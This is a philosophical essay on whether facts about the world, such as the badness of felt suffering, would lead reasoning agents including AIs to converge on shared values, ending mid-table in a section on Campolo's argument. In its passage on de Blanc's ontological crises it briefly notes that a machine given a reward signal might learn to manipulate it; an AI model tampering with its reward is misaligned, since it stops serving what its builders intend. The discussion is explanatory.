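# Can Facts About the World, Including Consciousness, Lead Reasoning Agents to the Same Values?

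## What it would mean for the world to supply values

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. A central dispute is whether values belong to the world, roughly as mass and temperature do, or only to the creatures who hold them. Some people who think values belong to the world infer that agents who study the same world and reason well about it should come to care about the same things.

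A comparison with ordinary belief makes the prediction attractive. Light is almost everywhere in our universe, so an agent that has to handle many different tasks will eventually learn something about electromagnetism, whatever it wanted at the start. The universe also contains suffering. The same agent will probably learn that certain brain states go with pleasant or awful experiences, and that rocks have no such states. Perhaps it will then learn that the awful experiences matter, and do something about them. Most versions of the idea rest on conscious experience, particularly its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels. Others rest on interests, needs or the flourishing of living things.

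### Four claims in one proposal

The step from "this hurts" to "it matters that this hurts" is much harder than the comparison with light suggests, and it helps to take the proposal apart. It contains four claims:

1. Grounding: some feature of the world makes things good or bad.
2. Learning: agents can find out that it does.
3. Motivation: finding this out changes what they pursue.
4. Convergence: agents who began with different values therefore come to share them.

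"Values" here means final values, the things an agent cares about for their own sake. Money is not a final value for someone who wants it only for what it buys. The ground of value is the feature that makes something good or bad. Value convergence is the process by which agents who start with different values come to share final values as they learn and reason.

Any of the first three claims can hold while the next one fails. For example, a ground of value could exist without being discovered. Suppose that suffering really is bad, and that a civilisation of scientists who feel nothing has mapped every nervous system within reach. They can predict each flinch and cry. Adding "and this is bad" to their theory wouldn't improve their predictions, so they never add it.

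It is more familiar for someone to learn what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people in a future with advanced AI would come to agree about ethics, suggests that many of us come to believe we ought to give money to charity and still don't. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can hold such a belief with no motivation at all. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, casts doubt on the link between moral judgement and motivation for minds in general.

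Moral facts could motivate agents without leading them all to the same values. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a scenario in which most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can discover moral facts and finds them motivating, but never has full control. These beings eventually become, or build, rational agents whose values are a compromise among the parts of the mind. The agents share a core of moral values, but each also keeps some values of its own. Depending on how large that individual share is, they may still want very different things, even though all of them have learned the moral facts and moved towards them.

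### What kind of fact would a moral fact be?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Among realists, ethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which observation and science can discover. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts do not reduce to natural ones, and typically add that we know them by intuition. Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Some anti-realists, called expressivists, think people use moral language to express attitudes. Others, called error theorists, think moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but fail because there are none.

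These borders are less tidy than the labels suggest. After several attempts to define "natural", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) concludes: "It's all a bit of a muddle." Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, but he counts himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we know moral facts through intuition and reflection instead of through science. G. E. Moore, the most famous non-naturalist, also held that non-moral facts fully ground the moral ones. So naturalists aren't the only ones who accept the grounding claim. The two camps differ over how we learn moral facts, and this matters a lot for the present question because two very differently built minds can study the same brain with instruments, but it is much less obvious that they would have the same intuitions about it.

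The encyclopedia also distinguishes particular moral facts, such as the fact that a certain massacre was wrong, from moral principles, such as the principle that genocide is wrong. The principle could be true even if nobody ever committed genocide. A philosopher can consistently hold that every particular instance of wrongness is a natural fact but that moral principles are not. So an agent might detect every instance of pain on a planet by observation and still need another source for the principle that pain is bad. A principle like this, which links a descriptive fact to a value, is called a bridge principle.

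Most realists also accept supervenience, the thesis that two possible worlds with all the same natural facts cannot differ in their moral facts. Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine, among others, reject it. If the thesis is right, two agents who study the same world are dealing with the same moral facts, if there are any. But they still need a way to infer those facts from the natural facts, which supervenience does not provide.

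Dai's list includes several possibilities if the grounding claim is false. There might be no facts about what everyone should value, but still facts about the right way to turn drives, emotions and intuitions into coherent preferences. Or each person might have to make up their own mind, though reflection would at least lead that person to a stable result. In a bleaker case, reflection is so sensitive to its starting conditions that its outcome depends on whether you drank a cup of coffee beforehand. The last possibility is that there are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational.

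### Hume's missing premise

The classic doubt about bridge principles comes from Hume, in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He asks the reader to consider wilful murder, an act everyone agrees is vicious, and look for the matter of fact that is its vice. The reader will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object," he writes. You find it only when you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. The passage's best-known remark comes a paragraph later, where Hume says that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". He says they should explain how this new relation can follow from premises that are entirely different from it.

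For example, "This dog is in pain; therefore this dog is in a bad state" is not a valid argument. Adding the bridge principle "if a state is painful, it is bad" makes it valid, but the conclusion then depends on that principle, and observing more dogs in pain does not support the principle.

Logical gaps like the one between "is" and "ought" also exist outside ethics. Nothing follows about temperature from the height of the mercury in a tube until someone adds a bridge principle that links the two. Physicists are justified in using such a principle because a theory that includes it predicts when water boils and how gases expand. So the gap between "is" and "ought" cannot by itself show that there are no moral facts. It does show the need for an account of what would justify a moral bridge principle.

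Hume drew the stronger conclusion that morality is not a matter of fact that the understanding can discover, and he compared virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which philosophers of his day located in the perceiver. Scholars still argue over what he meant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports "heated debate" about each of his main theses. But on any reading, he is challenging the learning claim. If he is right, an agent who lacked our sentiments could examine the murder forever without finding the vice.

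### Moore's open question

Someone might try to close the gap by definition. If "good" means "pleasant", we need no further premise to infer that something pleasant is good, just as we need none to infer that a bachelor is unmarried. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, tried to rule out every such definition.

Moore argued that if "good" meant "pleasant", then the question "Is pleasure good?" would amount to "Is pleasure pleasant?", and anyone who understood the words would already know the answer. But people who understand the words do ask whether pleasure is good, and some doubt it. The question is open, unlike "Are bachelors unmarried?", so "good" does not mean "pleasant". Moore thought that the same would happen with any definition, however complicated. He tried "that which we desire to desire", found that one can still sensibly ask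 whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and concluded that "good" names something simple and indefinable. Henry Sidgwick had already used the argument in passing against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes.

Moore's argument is only against definitions of "good". He allowed that whatever we desire to desire may in fact always be good, and he believed that some claims of the form "everything with such-and-such a natural property is good" are true. Whether things with that property are good can be an open question even if they all are.

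Naturalists have built their standard reply on this point. Water is H2O, and yet "water" does not mean "H2O". People used the word competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and one of them could have asked whether water is really H2O without any confusion. That question was open, and the two were the same stuff all along. Chemists found out the identity by investigation; no amount of reflection on the word would have produced it. In the same way, says the naturalist, goodness might be identical to some natural property even though no dictionary could tell us so. Most metaethicists accept that this reply defeats Moore's argument as an argument against naturalism in general, though many think it still succeeds against naturalism by definition. (Even that is in dispute. William Frankena complained in 1939 that someone who sincerely defines goodness as pleasure will find the question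 closed, so Moore was assuming what he had to prove.)

The reply establishes only a possibility. Chemists could take water apart, and its composition explained how it behaved. What comparable evidence could show how suffering and badness are related? Modern defenders of Moore raise a related worry. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson 2015), the most influential of them point to the trouble naturalists have in explaining the practical role of ethical concepts, which we use to deliberate and decide what to do. Learning that an act is wrong is supposed to bear on whether to do it, whereas learning that a glass contains H2O doesn't settle whether to drink it. One naturalist answer is that reasons for action are themselves natural facts, such as facts about what would satisfy an agent's desires. But then agents with different desires may have different reasons, which is a problem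 for anyone hoping that they will converge on the same values.

The water model itself raises a second problem. On a common account, "water" names H2O because H2O is what has regulated our use of the word. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers hold a different liquid, XYZ, which people there also call "water". Their word names XYZ, so they are not mistaken when they use it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the story to ethics in 1991. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, to blame and to guide action, as we do, but a different natural property regulates their use of the words. If moral words worked as "water" does, we and they would be talking about different things. Most people who consider the case judge that we and they disagree about what is right, which is evidence against the model, although some critics think our intuitions about such remote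 cases are too unstable to be strong evidence.

A naturalist who keeps the model faces a different problem. Two populations could each complete a correct science of what they call "good", agree on every natural fact, and still pursue different things.

### Agreement that only looks like value convergence

Agents can end up acting alike, or even wanting alike, for reasons that have nothing to do with a ground of value.

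Agents with different values most often agree because they need the same means. Almost any goal is easier to reach with resources, and people with very different ethical views agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Forethought doubts that this agreement would last once means were plentiful. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals today. But if both had far greater powers, the first might steer towards an undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences are left, which the second could regard as close to worthless.

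Agents who still differ may also strike a bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Each now behaves partly as the other would wish, though neither has changed their mind. A bargain can be very hard to recognise from outside. *How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision*, a reply to Dai's post, describes two AI systems that both decide against occupying many star systems, but for different reasons. One of those reasons might be "acausal trade", a bargain between parties who never communicate but can each work out what the other would do. Dai leaves such bargains off his list because he is asking what agents should value, which a bargain doesn't change. In practice, the way to test for a bargain is to ask whether Bob would keep recycling if Annie moved away.

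Pressure makes this harder still, because people who give in to it at first can later come to hold the new values sincerely. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons today sincerely disapprove of the practice. Their values moved towards those of their neighbours, but it would be odd to attribute the change to the discovery of a fact about marriage.

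Moral agreement can also come from a shared origin. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they went. Forethought thinks that human moral agreement may be largely of this kind, because our views have not yet moved far from where they started. This fits Hume's view that no nation or person had ever wholly lacked the moral sentiments, which he traced to the human constitution. One commenter on Dai's post similarly suggests that intelligent species in general might share preferences because evolution shaped them alike, with no moral facts involved. Evidence about whether the world supplies values would therefore have to come from agents that started far apart, which is why Forethought asks whether aliens and AIs would end up where humans do.

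### Truth and convergence can come apart

Moral realism does not guarantee convergence, since agents might be unable to discover the moral truth, or might discover it and not care. Forethought adds that if realism is true, the correct view may well strike most people as strange or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people to act, those who suspect what they would learn have a reason not to look. Forethought still considers convergence more likely if realism is true than if it is false, but far from assured.

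People can also converge on values without those values being true. Much of the world has moved towards liberal and democratic values over the last few centuries, but not necessarily because it discovered that they were right. Forethought points out that people who grew up with modern values will naturally think history was heading the right way, and that if China had industrialised first, the values that spread might have been less individualistic.

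Agreement among physicists about light is evidence because light itself helps explain why they agree. Agreement about suffering would be evidence in the same way if the badness of suffering helped explain it. It would be much weaker evidence if common ancestry or a trade treaty explained the agreement just as well. Some naturalists reply that the two kinds of explanation need not compete. David Copp holds that to be good just is to be conducive to social cooperation, so when evolution inclines us to approve of whatever helps us cooperate, it inclines us to approve of what is good. This reply will persuade only someone who already accepts Copp's account of goodness.

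## Whether learning moves values as it moves beliefs

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams distinguished science from ethics by asking what would explain agreement in each. He wrote that people pursuing a scientific question should ideally converge on an answer, and that the best explanation of their convergence would include the fact that the answer represents how things are. He saw no coherent hope of such an explanation for general ethical questions. He thought human beings might well come to share an ethical outlook, but that it would be a mistake to say they agreed because of how things are ethically.

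### What would explain the agreement

On this view, we learn little from counting disagreements. Two children who want the same bun disagree about who should have it, but nobody concludes that one of them has misperceived the bun. Williams asked what would explain the end of a disagreement under the best conditions anyone could coherently hope for.

Richard Rorty and others thought that the scientific half of the contrast was already empty. If "the world" means a world of grass, stars and tables, then saying that grass affects our beliefs about grass only repeats those beliefs. If it means a world prior to all description, nobody can say anything about it. Williams replied that we can describe the world using only the beliefs that depend least on our own peculiarities, so that investigators very unlike us could reach them too. He called the result the "absolute conception" of the world. The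 concept of green would not belong to it, because seeing green takes eyes like ours, and Williams suspected that the concept of grass wouldn't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the absolute conception also has to include and explain all the other ways of representing the world, so it should explain why creatures with our eyes see grass as they do.

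Williams accepted that we still know grass is green, and he was almost as willing to count some ethical judgments as knowledge. These judgments use "thick" concepts such as *coward*, *brutality* and *gratitude*, which give people reasons to act but can also be applied wrongly. People who have learned such a concept often agree at once about whether it fits a new case. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members all use the same thick concepts and never step back to question them. He was willing to say that these people have ethical knowledge, because they apply their words with care and withdraw a judgment when the circumstances turn out to be different from what they supposed.

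Someone who learns how colour vision works doesn't lose confidence in colours, because the theory that explains why grass looks green also shows that colour vision is a good way of finding things in the physical world. An explanation of why a society prizes chastity, an example from Hilary Putnam's lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, might likewise show that the concept helps people find their way around that society. But a member who has begun to reflect wants to know whether her society's way of life is a good one compared with others. To answer that, she will need abstract words such as "right", and the facts don't guide the use of "right" in the way they guide the use of "coward". Williams concluded that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge, because it unsettles the old concepts without putting new knowledge in their place. If he is right, learning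 changes people's values but need not bring them closer to a truth about value.

He also rejected the comparison with mathematics, which appeals to many realists because mathematicians agree without observing numbers. He pointed out that every consistent piece of mathematics is part of mathematics, even if it is too dull to pursue. But two consistent bodies of ethical thought can conflict, and then they cannot both belong to one subject.

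A realist can begin a reply with a point from Putnam's lecture. "Supply" and "demand" have no definition in the language of physics, so it makes no sense to ask a physicist to explain how they are related. Presumably the facts about markets still explain why economists agree about them. A fact can therefore explain agreement even if the absolute conception has no concept for it. A realist about suffering can argue that the same is true of pain. An investigator who has never felt anything may have no concept of pain, but whether a dog is in pain is a matter of fact, and when people who watch the dog closely agree that things are going badly for it, its pain is a large part of the reason.

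This counts against the idea that only the facts of an ideal physics can explain agreement. But Williams also demands a theory of error, an explanation of why some people go wrong, and this doesn't yet provide one. An economist can say what a merchant overlooked when he expected a poor harvest to make bread cheaper. But suppose an onlooker sees that the dog is in pain, correctly predicts everything it will do, and shrugs. He hasn't overlooked the pain, so the realist has to say he has missed a further fact, that the pain is bad, and then show that this fact helped bring everyone else to agree.

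Williams thought there was one intelligible way people might reach ethical agreement, though he considered it unlikely to succeed. Facts about human needs and motives might show which kind of social world would be best for human beings. People would then converge by coming to live that life and to have the desires that belong to it, and their shared ethical beliefs would mostly follow from this. He doubted that human nature is definite enough for this, and asked readers to compare Aristotle's list of the virtues with any list a modern author would write. Even complete success would fall far short of agreement among reasoning agents in general, because the conclusions would follow from human nature and so would be for humans. Other animals would at most benefit from them, and Williams thought that our ethical relations with extraterrestrials might amount to the rules of a nonaggression treaty.

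### Two agents and the same evidence

Evidence can easily settle a question of fact between two agents without changing their values, as a small calculation shows. Ines and Karl run a seafood kitchen and disagree about whether crabs feel pain. Ines gives it a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.2, and Karl gives it 0.8. They then make five observations, such as one crab guarding an injured leg and another abandoning a good shelter to avoid a shock. Suppose that each observation is four times as likely if crabs feel pain as if they don't, and that the observations are independent of one another. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, Ines and Karl should each multiply their odds that crabs feel pain by four after every observation.

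| Observations so far | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.9998 |

After two observations Ines believes what Karl believed at the start, and after five they are both practically certain. Their starting points mattered little, as long as neither was exactly 0 or 1. This pattern makes the comparison with light attractive.

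Now they must decide whether to stun each crab before boiling it. If they stun it, each loses 3 units of utility in time and equipment. Ines assigns a utility of −10 to a crab's being boiled in pain, and Karl assigns 0. At the start, Ines expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 units by boiling a crab unstunned, which is less than 3, so neither she nor Karl stuns. After the five observations she expects to lose 9.96, so she buys the equipment. Karl is now slightly more certain than she is that the crabs are in pain, but he still doesn't stun, so the two act differently even though they now agree about crabs.

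The utilities never changed, because nothing in the procedure could change them. Decision theorists represent an agent with two separate functions, one for how likely each state of the world is and one for how good it is, and Bayes's theorem revises only the first. One might reasonably object that this builds the conclusion into the model. People are often unsure what matters, and they seem to learn more about it over time.

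So let Ines and Karl be unsure whether pain is bad, and treat this as one more hypothesis. Call it M. Ines gives M a credence of 0.5 and Karl gives it 0.01. How should they revise these credences when they see a crab guard its leg? Bayes's theorem says that

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E),

where E is the observation. A crab in pain will guard its leg whether or not its pain is bad. P(E | M) is therefore the same as P(E | not M), both are equal to P(E), and the fraction comes to 1. Ines stays at 0.5 and Karl at 0.01, and a thousand further crabs would make no difference.

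Some moral credences do change. Suppose that boiling these crabs alive is bad if and only if crabs feel pain and pain is bad, and that whether crabs feel pain is independent of whether pain is bad. Ines's credence that boiling them is bad rises from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.498, and Karl's rises from 0.008 to about 0.01. The observations nearly quintuple Ines's credence in a moral claim, so evidence does bear on ethics. But they affect that claim only through the bridge principle "if a state is painful, it is bad", and neither Ines nor Karl can become more confident that boiling the crabs is bad than they are in the principle.

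To raise that ceiling, Ines and Karl would need an observation that is more likely if pain is bad than if it isn't. Reports from creatures who have suffered might qualify. If Ines thinks sufferers are three times as likely to call pain bad if it is bad as if it isn't, their testimony raises her probability that pain is bad from 0.5 to 0.75. The same ratio would raise Karl's from 0.01 to about 0.03. But the ratio depends on a view about how the badness of pain would affect what people say, which is another claim linking a descriptive fact to a value, and Karl may not share it. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection would have led us to judge pain bad whether or not it was bad independently of our attitudes. Anyone who accepts this will consider the testimony equally likely either way and leave their probability unchanged. Some hedonists answer that to feel pain is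 already to be acquainted with its badness. If they are right, Ines and Karl would learn more about whether pain is bad by feeling it themselves than by watching crabs.

### When the concepts themselves change

Ines and Karl had a fixed list of possibilities, and they learned which one was actual. Sometimes learning replaces the list, and then an agent's values can change without any new evidence about what is good. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described how this could happen to a machine. Its programmers might give it a classical picture of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If it later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal will refer to things it no longer believes in. De Blanc called this an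 ontological crisis, because an agent's "ontology" is its stock of basic concepts for describing the world.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the machine's inputs, such as a reward signal, since the possible inputs stay the same whatever theory the machine uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build the machine care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the machine might learn to manipulate. He therefore looked for a way to translate the old goal into the new ontology.

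De Blanc's method starts with the old utility function U, which assigns numbers to the states of the old ontology. A map φ takes each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over old states, and the agent values the new state by averaging U over that distribution. The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted each model to reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. If a new state is translated into the old ontology, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and a second map translates the result back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for what the agent would observe as well as for what would happen. A program then searched for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

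He tried it on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four places until it discovers a fifth. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the five-place model to the same end of the four-place model, and split the middle place about evenly between the two old middle places. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

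A goal at the end of the corridor carries over easily when an agent discovers that the corridor has a different number of places, but goals in the middle carry over less well. De Blanc does not work through such goals himself, but his published matrices can be applied to them. If two agents believe in four places, one wanting the second and the other the third, and they discover that there are five, the first agent still heads for the second place but the other now heads for the fourth. Their goals were next to each other and are now two steps apart. If two agents instead believe in five places, one wanting the third and the other the fourth, and they discover that there are only four, both now prefer the third, although the agent who already wanted the third only just prefers it to the second. The discovery moves the first pair's goals apart and brings the second pair's together, though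 neither pair has learned anything about which places are worth standing in.

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc, and it is practical only for small models. Still, these toy agents illustrate a question that the AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked about ethics. He proposes asking how far people's values would converge or diverge as their ontologies improved, instead of the yes-or-no question of whether moral facts exist. At what Ngo calls the realist end of the spectrum, values that began far apart turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing and become nearly identical. At the anti-realist end, small differences in how people reformulate their values cause even nearly identical ones to diverge widely. This use of "realist" is looser than usual, since values could converge without being true.

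One of Ngo's cases involves an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to revise. The egoist used to care about "her future self", but she now believes there is no single such person, only people who are her to a greater or lesser extent. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist will begin to place some value on the experiences of people who are partially her, whom she previously ignored, and this brings her closer to the utilitarian.

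She could instead conclude that her concern for the woman she will be in forty years was a mistake, since that woman is only slightly her. Parfit took seriously the claim that, on his view, we have no special reason to care about our own futures. She would then care about less than she did before, and would have moved away from the utilitarian. If Parfit is right, her old concept of personal identity doesn't fit the facts, but she still has to decide what to do with the concern she had attached to it.

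In Ngo's other case, two people who agree about almost everything believe in a duty not to coerce anyone, and both make real sacrifices to keep it. Then they come to think of a person as made up of many subagents, including ones that care about career, relationships and morality. They now have to decide whether it is coercion when the moral subagent uses guilt to bully the others. One decides that the duty concerns only other people, and goes on forcing herself to do the right thing. The other decides that it also covers coercion within a person, and starts to let his conscience coerce him less. It's hard to say that either has misunderstood the belief they shared.

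The argument now depends on which reformulations are reasonable, as Ngo recognises. If any reformulation were allowed, an agent could pretend that the old ontology was true, and values would never have to merge. It seems irrational to say "I no longer think that souls are a meaningful concept, but I still value people's souls." To explain what makes this irrational, Ngo asks the same question about rationality as he asked about morality. People have views about what is reasonable, and these views also change as their ontologies improve. If the views strongly converge, we can define "reasonable" by the point they converge on. If they scatter, he accepts that any reformulation is allowed.

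Ngo is more hopeful about rationality than about morality, because mathematics constrains what counts as rational. An agent with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of bets that each look attractive to it but together guarantee a loss. We can therefore tell someone who refuses to be rational, "you lose," and Ngo thinks this becomes more forceful the bigger the world is. In his example, two people care only about wealth, and one has a discount rate a single percentage point higher. After a millennium, the more patient one is about 20,000 times richer. But the less patient one loses by his own standard, because he wanted to be rich. The argument would not sway an agent who wanted something else and pursued it efficiently.

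Ngo was most impressed by functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. A selfish agent who adopts it will often act more like an altruist, for reasons similar to those behind the question "what if everyone did that?" He says this case let him see for the first time how moral realism could be coherent. But the agent has only changed its mind about how to get what it wants, and its final values are as selfish as before.

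### Whether full information and coherence are enough

The agents considered so far knew little and revised their values piecemeal. They might converge if they knew everything relevant and had resolved every conflict among their desires. Michael Smith defended a claim of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that you have a reason to do something in certain circumstances if you would want yourself to do it in those circumstances if you were fully rational. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making your desires more coherent and unified, much as a scientist looks for a theory that ties scattered observations together. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He also thought that our talk of reasons presupposes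 this convergence, so if it would not happen, there are no such reasons.

This allows for ordinary differences of taste. Smith counts a person's preferences among her circumstances, so someone who loves wine and someone who loves beer can agree that a wine lover has reason to go to the wine bar. They must agree about how anyone with those preferences should act.

Smith's main evidence that the desires of rational agents converge was that moral argument has tended to produce agreement, for example about slavery, though such agreement can have many causes. David Sobel replied in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had given no good reason to believe that they do. In earlier work on well-being, Sobel had also raised doubts about whether "full information" picks out a single standpoint. To know what a life is worth, you may need to know what it is like from the inside,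 and no one can hold every life in mind at once. Living them one after another doesn't obviously help, because a quiet life in a remote village probably feels different to someone who has just spent thirty years as a film star.

Street gave the best-known example on the other side, which she took from Allan Gibbard. She imagines an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who was reputed to enjoy cruelty. This Caligula knows all the non-moral facts, including how his victims feel. His aims are consistent, and he values torturing people for fun above all else. Street concludes that he is not making a mistake. In her view, he has most reason to torture people, horrible as that is for the rest of us, because his reasons depend on what he values and his values are fully coherent.

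Tests of rationality such as coherence do rule out some strange characters. Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains on every day except future Tuesdays. In reply to Street, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, and he wakes to regret the agonising operation he cheerfully scheduled for that day. Street had observed that the earlier and later stages of such a man would conflict, which gives him a reason, by his own standards, to want different preferences. Caligula has no such reason, because he wants the same thing from one day to the next.

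Caligula hates his own pain and enjoys everyone else's, but these desires are unified by the principle that he should enjoy himself and others should suffer. Smith could object that the desires still lack unity, because pain is much the same wherever it occurs and a more unified set would treat it all alike. This objection assumes that the line between Caligula and others is arbitrary. To show that, one needs a standard for which differences matter, and coherence doesn't provide one. Even if Caligula did have to treat all pain alike, he could do so by learning to enjoy his own.

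Followers of Kant believe that practical reason itself commits agents to some shared values. Christine Korsgaard argues that when you act for a reason, you treat your ends as worth pursuing because you have chosen them. You must therefore value your own capacity to choose and, if you are consistent, value it in other people too. Street denies that practical reason commits anyone to so much, and the last step does look vulnerable, since Caligula may value his capacity to choose precisely because it is his. If Korsgaard is right, however, Caligula is irrational, and rational agents would share some moral values. They would get these values from thinking about what it is to act for a reason and would not need to examine nervous systems, so the convergence would not be grounded in a feature of the world such as felt pain.

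A moral realist can say more simply that Caligula is coherent, well informed about everything else, and wrong, because he doesn't know that suffering is bad. This position is consistent, but it changes what "full information" means. If full information includes the fact that suffering is bad, then every fully informed agent knows it by definition, which won't persuade anyone who doubts that there is such a fact. If full information covers only the facts that both sides already accept, then Caligula has all of it. Either way, the claim that fully informed agents would agree doesn't show whether there is a moral fact for them to find.

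The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different worry, that idealizing an agent may not give a single result. He considers the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. This view is easy to apply to some agents. If programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a machine, in a form that its reasoning never changes, it will still aim to maximise them however much it learns. Humans, by contrast, have desires, habits and intuitions that partly conflict, and the idealization is supposed to work out what they add up to. Carlsmith argues that different reasonable procedures may give different answers.

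He gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. Should your idealized self read it? Beforehand you might call the book brainwashing, and afterwards you would say that it opened your eyes. People who spend time in a machine that produces bliss might similarly come out convinced that bliss is the highest good. Either they have discovered something that the rest of us are missing or they have become addicts. More information won't settle which description is right, because the dispute is about which information ought to change a person's values, and how. The order could matter too, since you might end up with a different outlook if you read the Stoics before the novel rather than after it.

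Letting people choose their own procedure is difficult because many people are as divided about how to resolve their conflicts as they are about the conflicts themselves, and some would choose a procedure that locked in their present errors. Using the procedure they would choose if they were idealized requires first saying how to idealize them. It also isn't enough that people approve of a procedure after going through it, since anyone who could brainwash you into loving paperclips could also make you grateful for the brainwashing.

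A realist can say, as Carlsmith's subjectivist cannot, that the best way to idealize an agent is whichever way leads it to the moral facts. Carlsmith compares this to telling the time, where the ideal judge is the one who gets the time right. But we can identify a good judge of time because we can look at a clock. If we already knew the moral facts, we could identify the right procedure in the same way, and we wouldn't need to ask where idealized agents end up. As long as we don't know them, agreement reached through one favoured procedure is weak evidence. Agreement under many different procedures, whatever the order in which people learned things, would be better evidence.

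Carlsmith thinks there may be some agreement of this sort among the many people he could become. He expects few of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or filling the universe with helium. But they all start from his values, so agreement among his idealized selves is no reason to expect Caligula or the paperclip machine to agree with them, since both start from different values.

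## The argument that enough knowledge makes a conscious agent moral

Street's Caligula knows how his victims feel and tortures them anyway. Michele Campolo, a researcher who wants to build AI systems that can reason about right and wrong for themselves, would say that Caligula still lacks a lot of knowledge. Campolo argues that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. He calls this a bold statement and presents his argument for it as speculative. He starts with a creature that only pursues rewards and tries to show how learning could turn it into one that cares about strangers.

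Campolo also gives a more exact version: for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge such that the agent acts morally if it has that knowledge. This doesn't imply that an agent who has become moral will stay moral as it learns more. An altruist might have all the knowledge she needs and then read Carlsmith's novel, which turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. Agents will converge only if something like the looser version is true, so that past some point further learning no longer leads them away from morality.

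### What the terms cover

A conscious agent, in Campolo's sense, has experiences that feel good or bad, and what it knows can change how it behaves. It can also roughly distinguish what it does from what happens to it, as you can distinguish raising your arm from having someone else lift it. A being that felt things but experienced everything as happening to it would not count.

Knowledge here means whatever results from experience and from reasoning about it, including knowing what a toothache feels like. It doesn't require language. Campolo's caveman, Argh, throws two stones against a wall, sees which one survives better, and keeps that one for making a tool.

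An agent acts rationally if it can roughly tell reliable ways of acquiring knowledge from unreliable ones and acts on what it learns from the reliable ones. If it finds that one action is better than another in some context or for some task, it takes the better one. If Argh had tested the stones and then absent-mindedly kept the weaker one, he would have acted irrationally.

To act morally, an agent must take other beings' experiences into account, favour good experiences over bad ones, and be fairly impartial about whose they are. It must also do this because its own reasoning has led it to think these things important. A four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to upset her strict parents fails the second requirement, and so does a robot that picks its actions at random and has so far happened to behave well.

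This definition doesn't directly assume the conclusion, since it doesn't say that any agent will meet it. But Campolo deliberately keeps the first criterion loose, and says that it mostly requires an agent not to do things almost everyone would recognise as very bad, such as killing many people for entertainment. A hermit who harms nobody and never thinks about other people meets that standard, though he shows none of the impartial concern in the definition. Two agents could also both meet it and disagree about whether to kill one person to save five, or whether animals matter as much as people. So if the thesis is true on the loose reading, agents would share a minimum of decency but might still have very different final values.

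The definition of rational action has a larger effect on the argument. Under this definition, a rational agent does what it knows to be better, so someone who knows she ought to give to charity but doesn't is irrational. Every agent that is rational in this sense is therefore motivated to act on its moral knowledge, and it becomes important to show that knowledge makes agents rational in this sense.

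### From reward to concern for others

Campolo argues by following an agent as it learns. He says openly how much support he has for each step, and he has less as the agent gets closer to morality.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs are usually more useful than false ones | An argument about what helps across many tasks |
| Reward therefore teaches the agent to seek reliable knowledge and act on it | An argument, with some exceptions |
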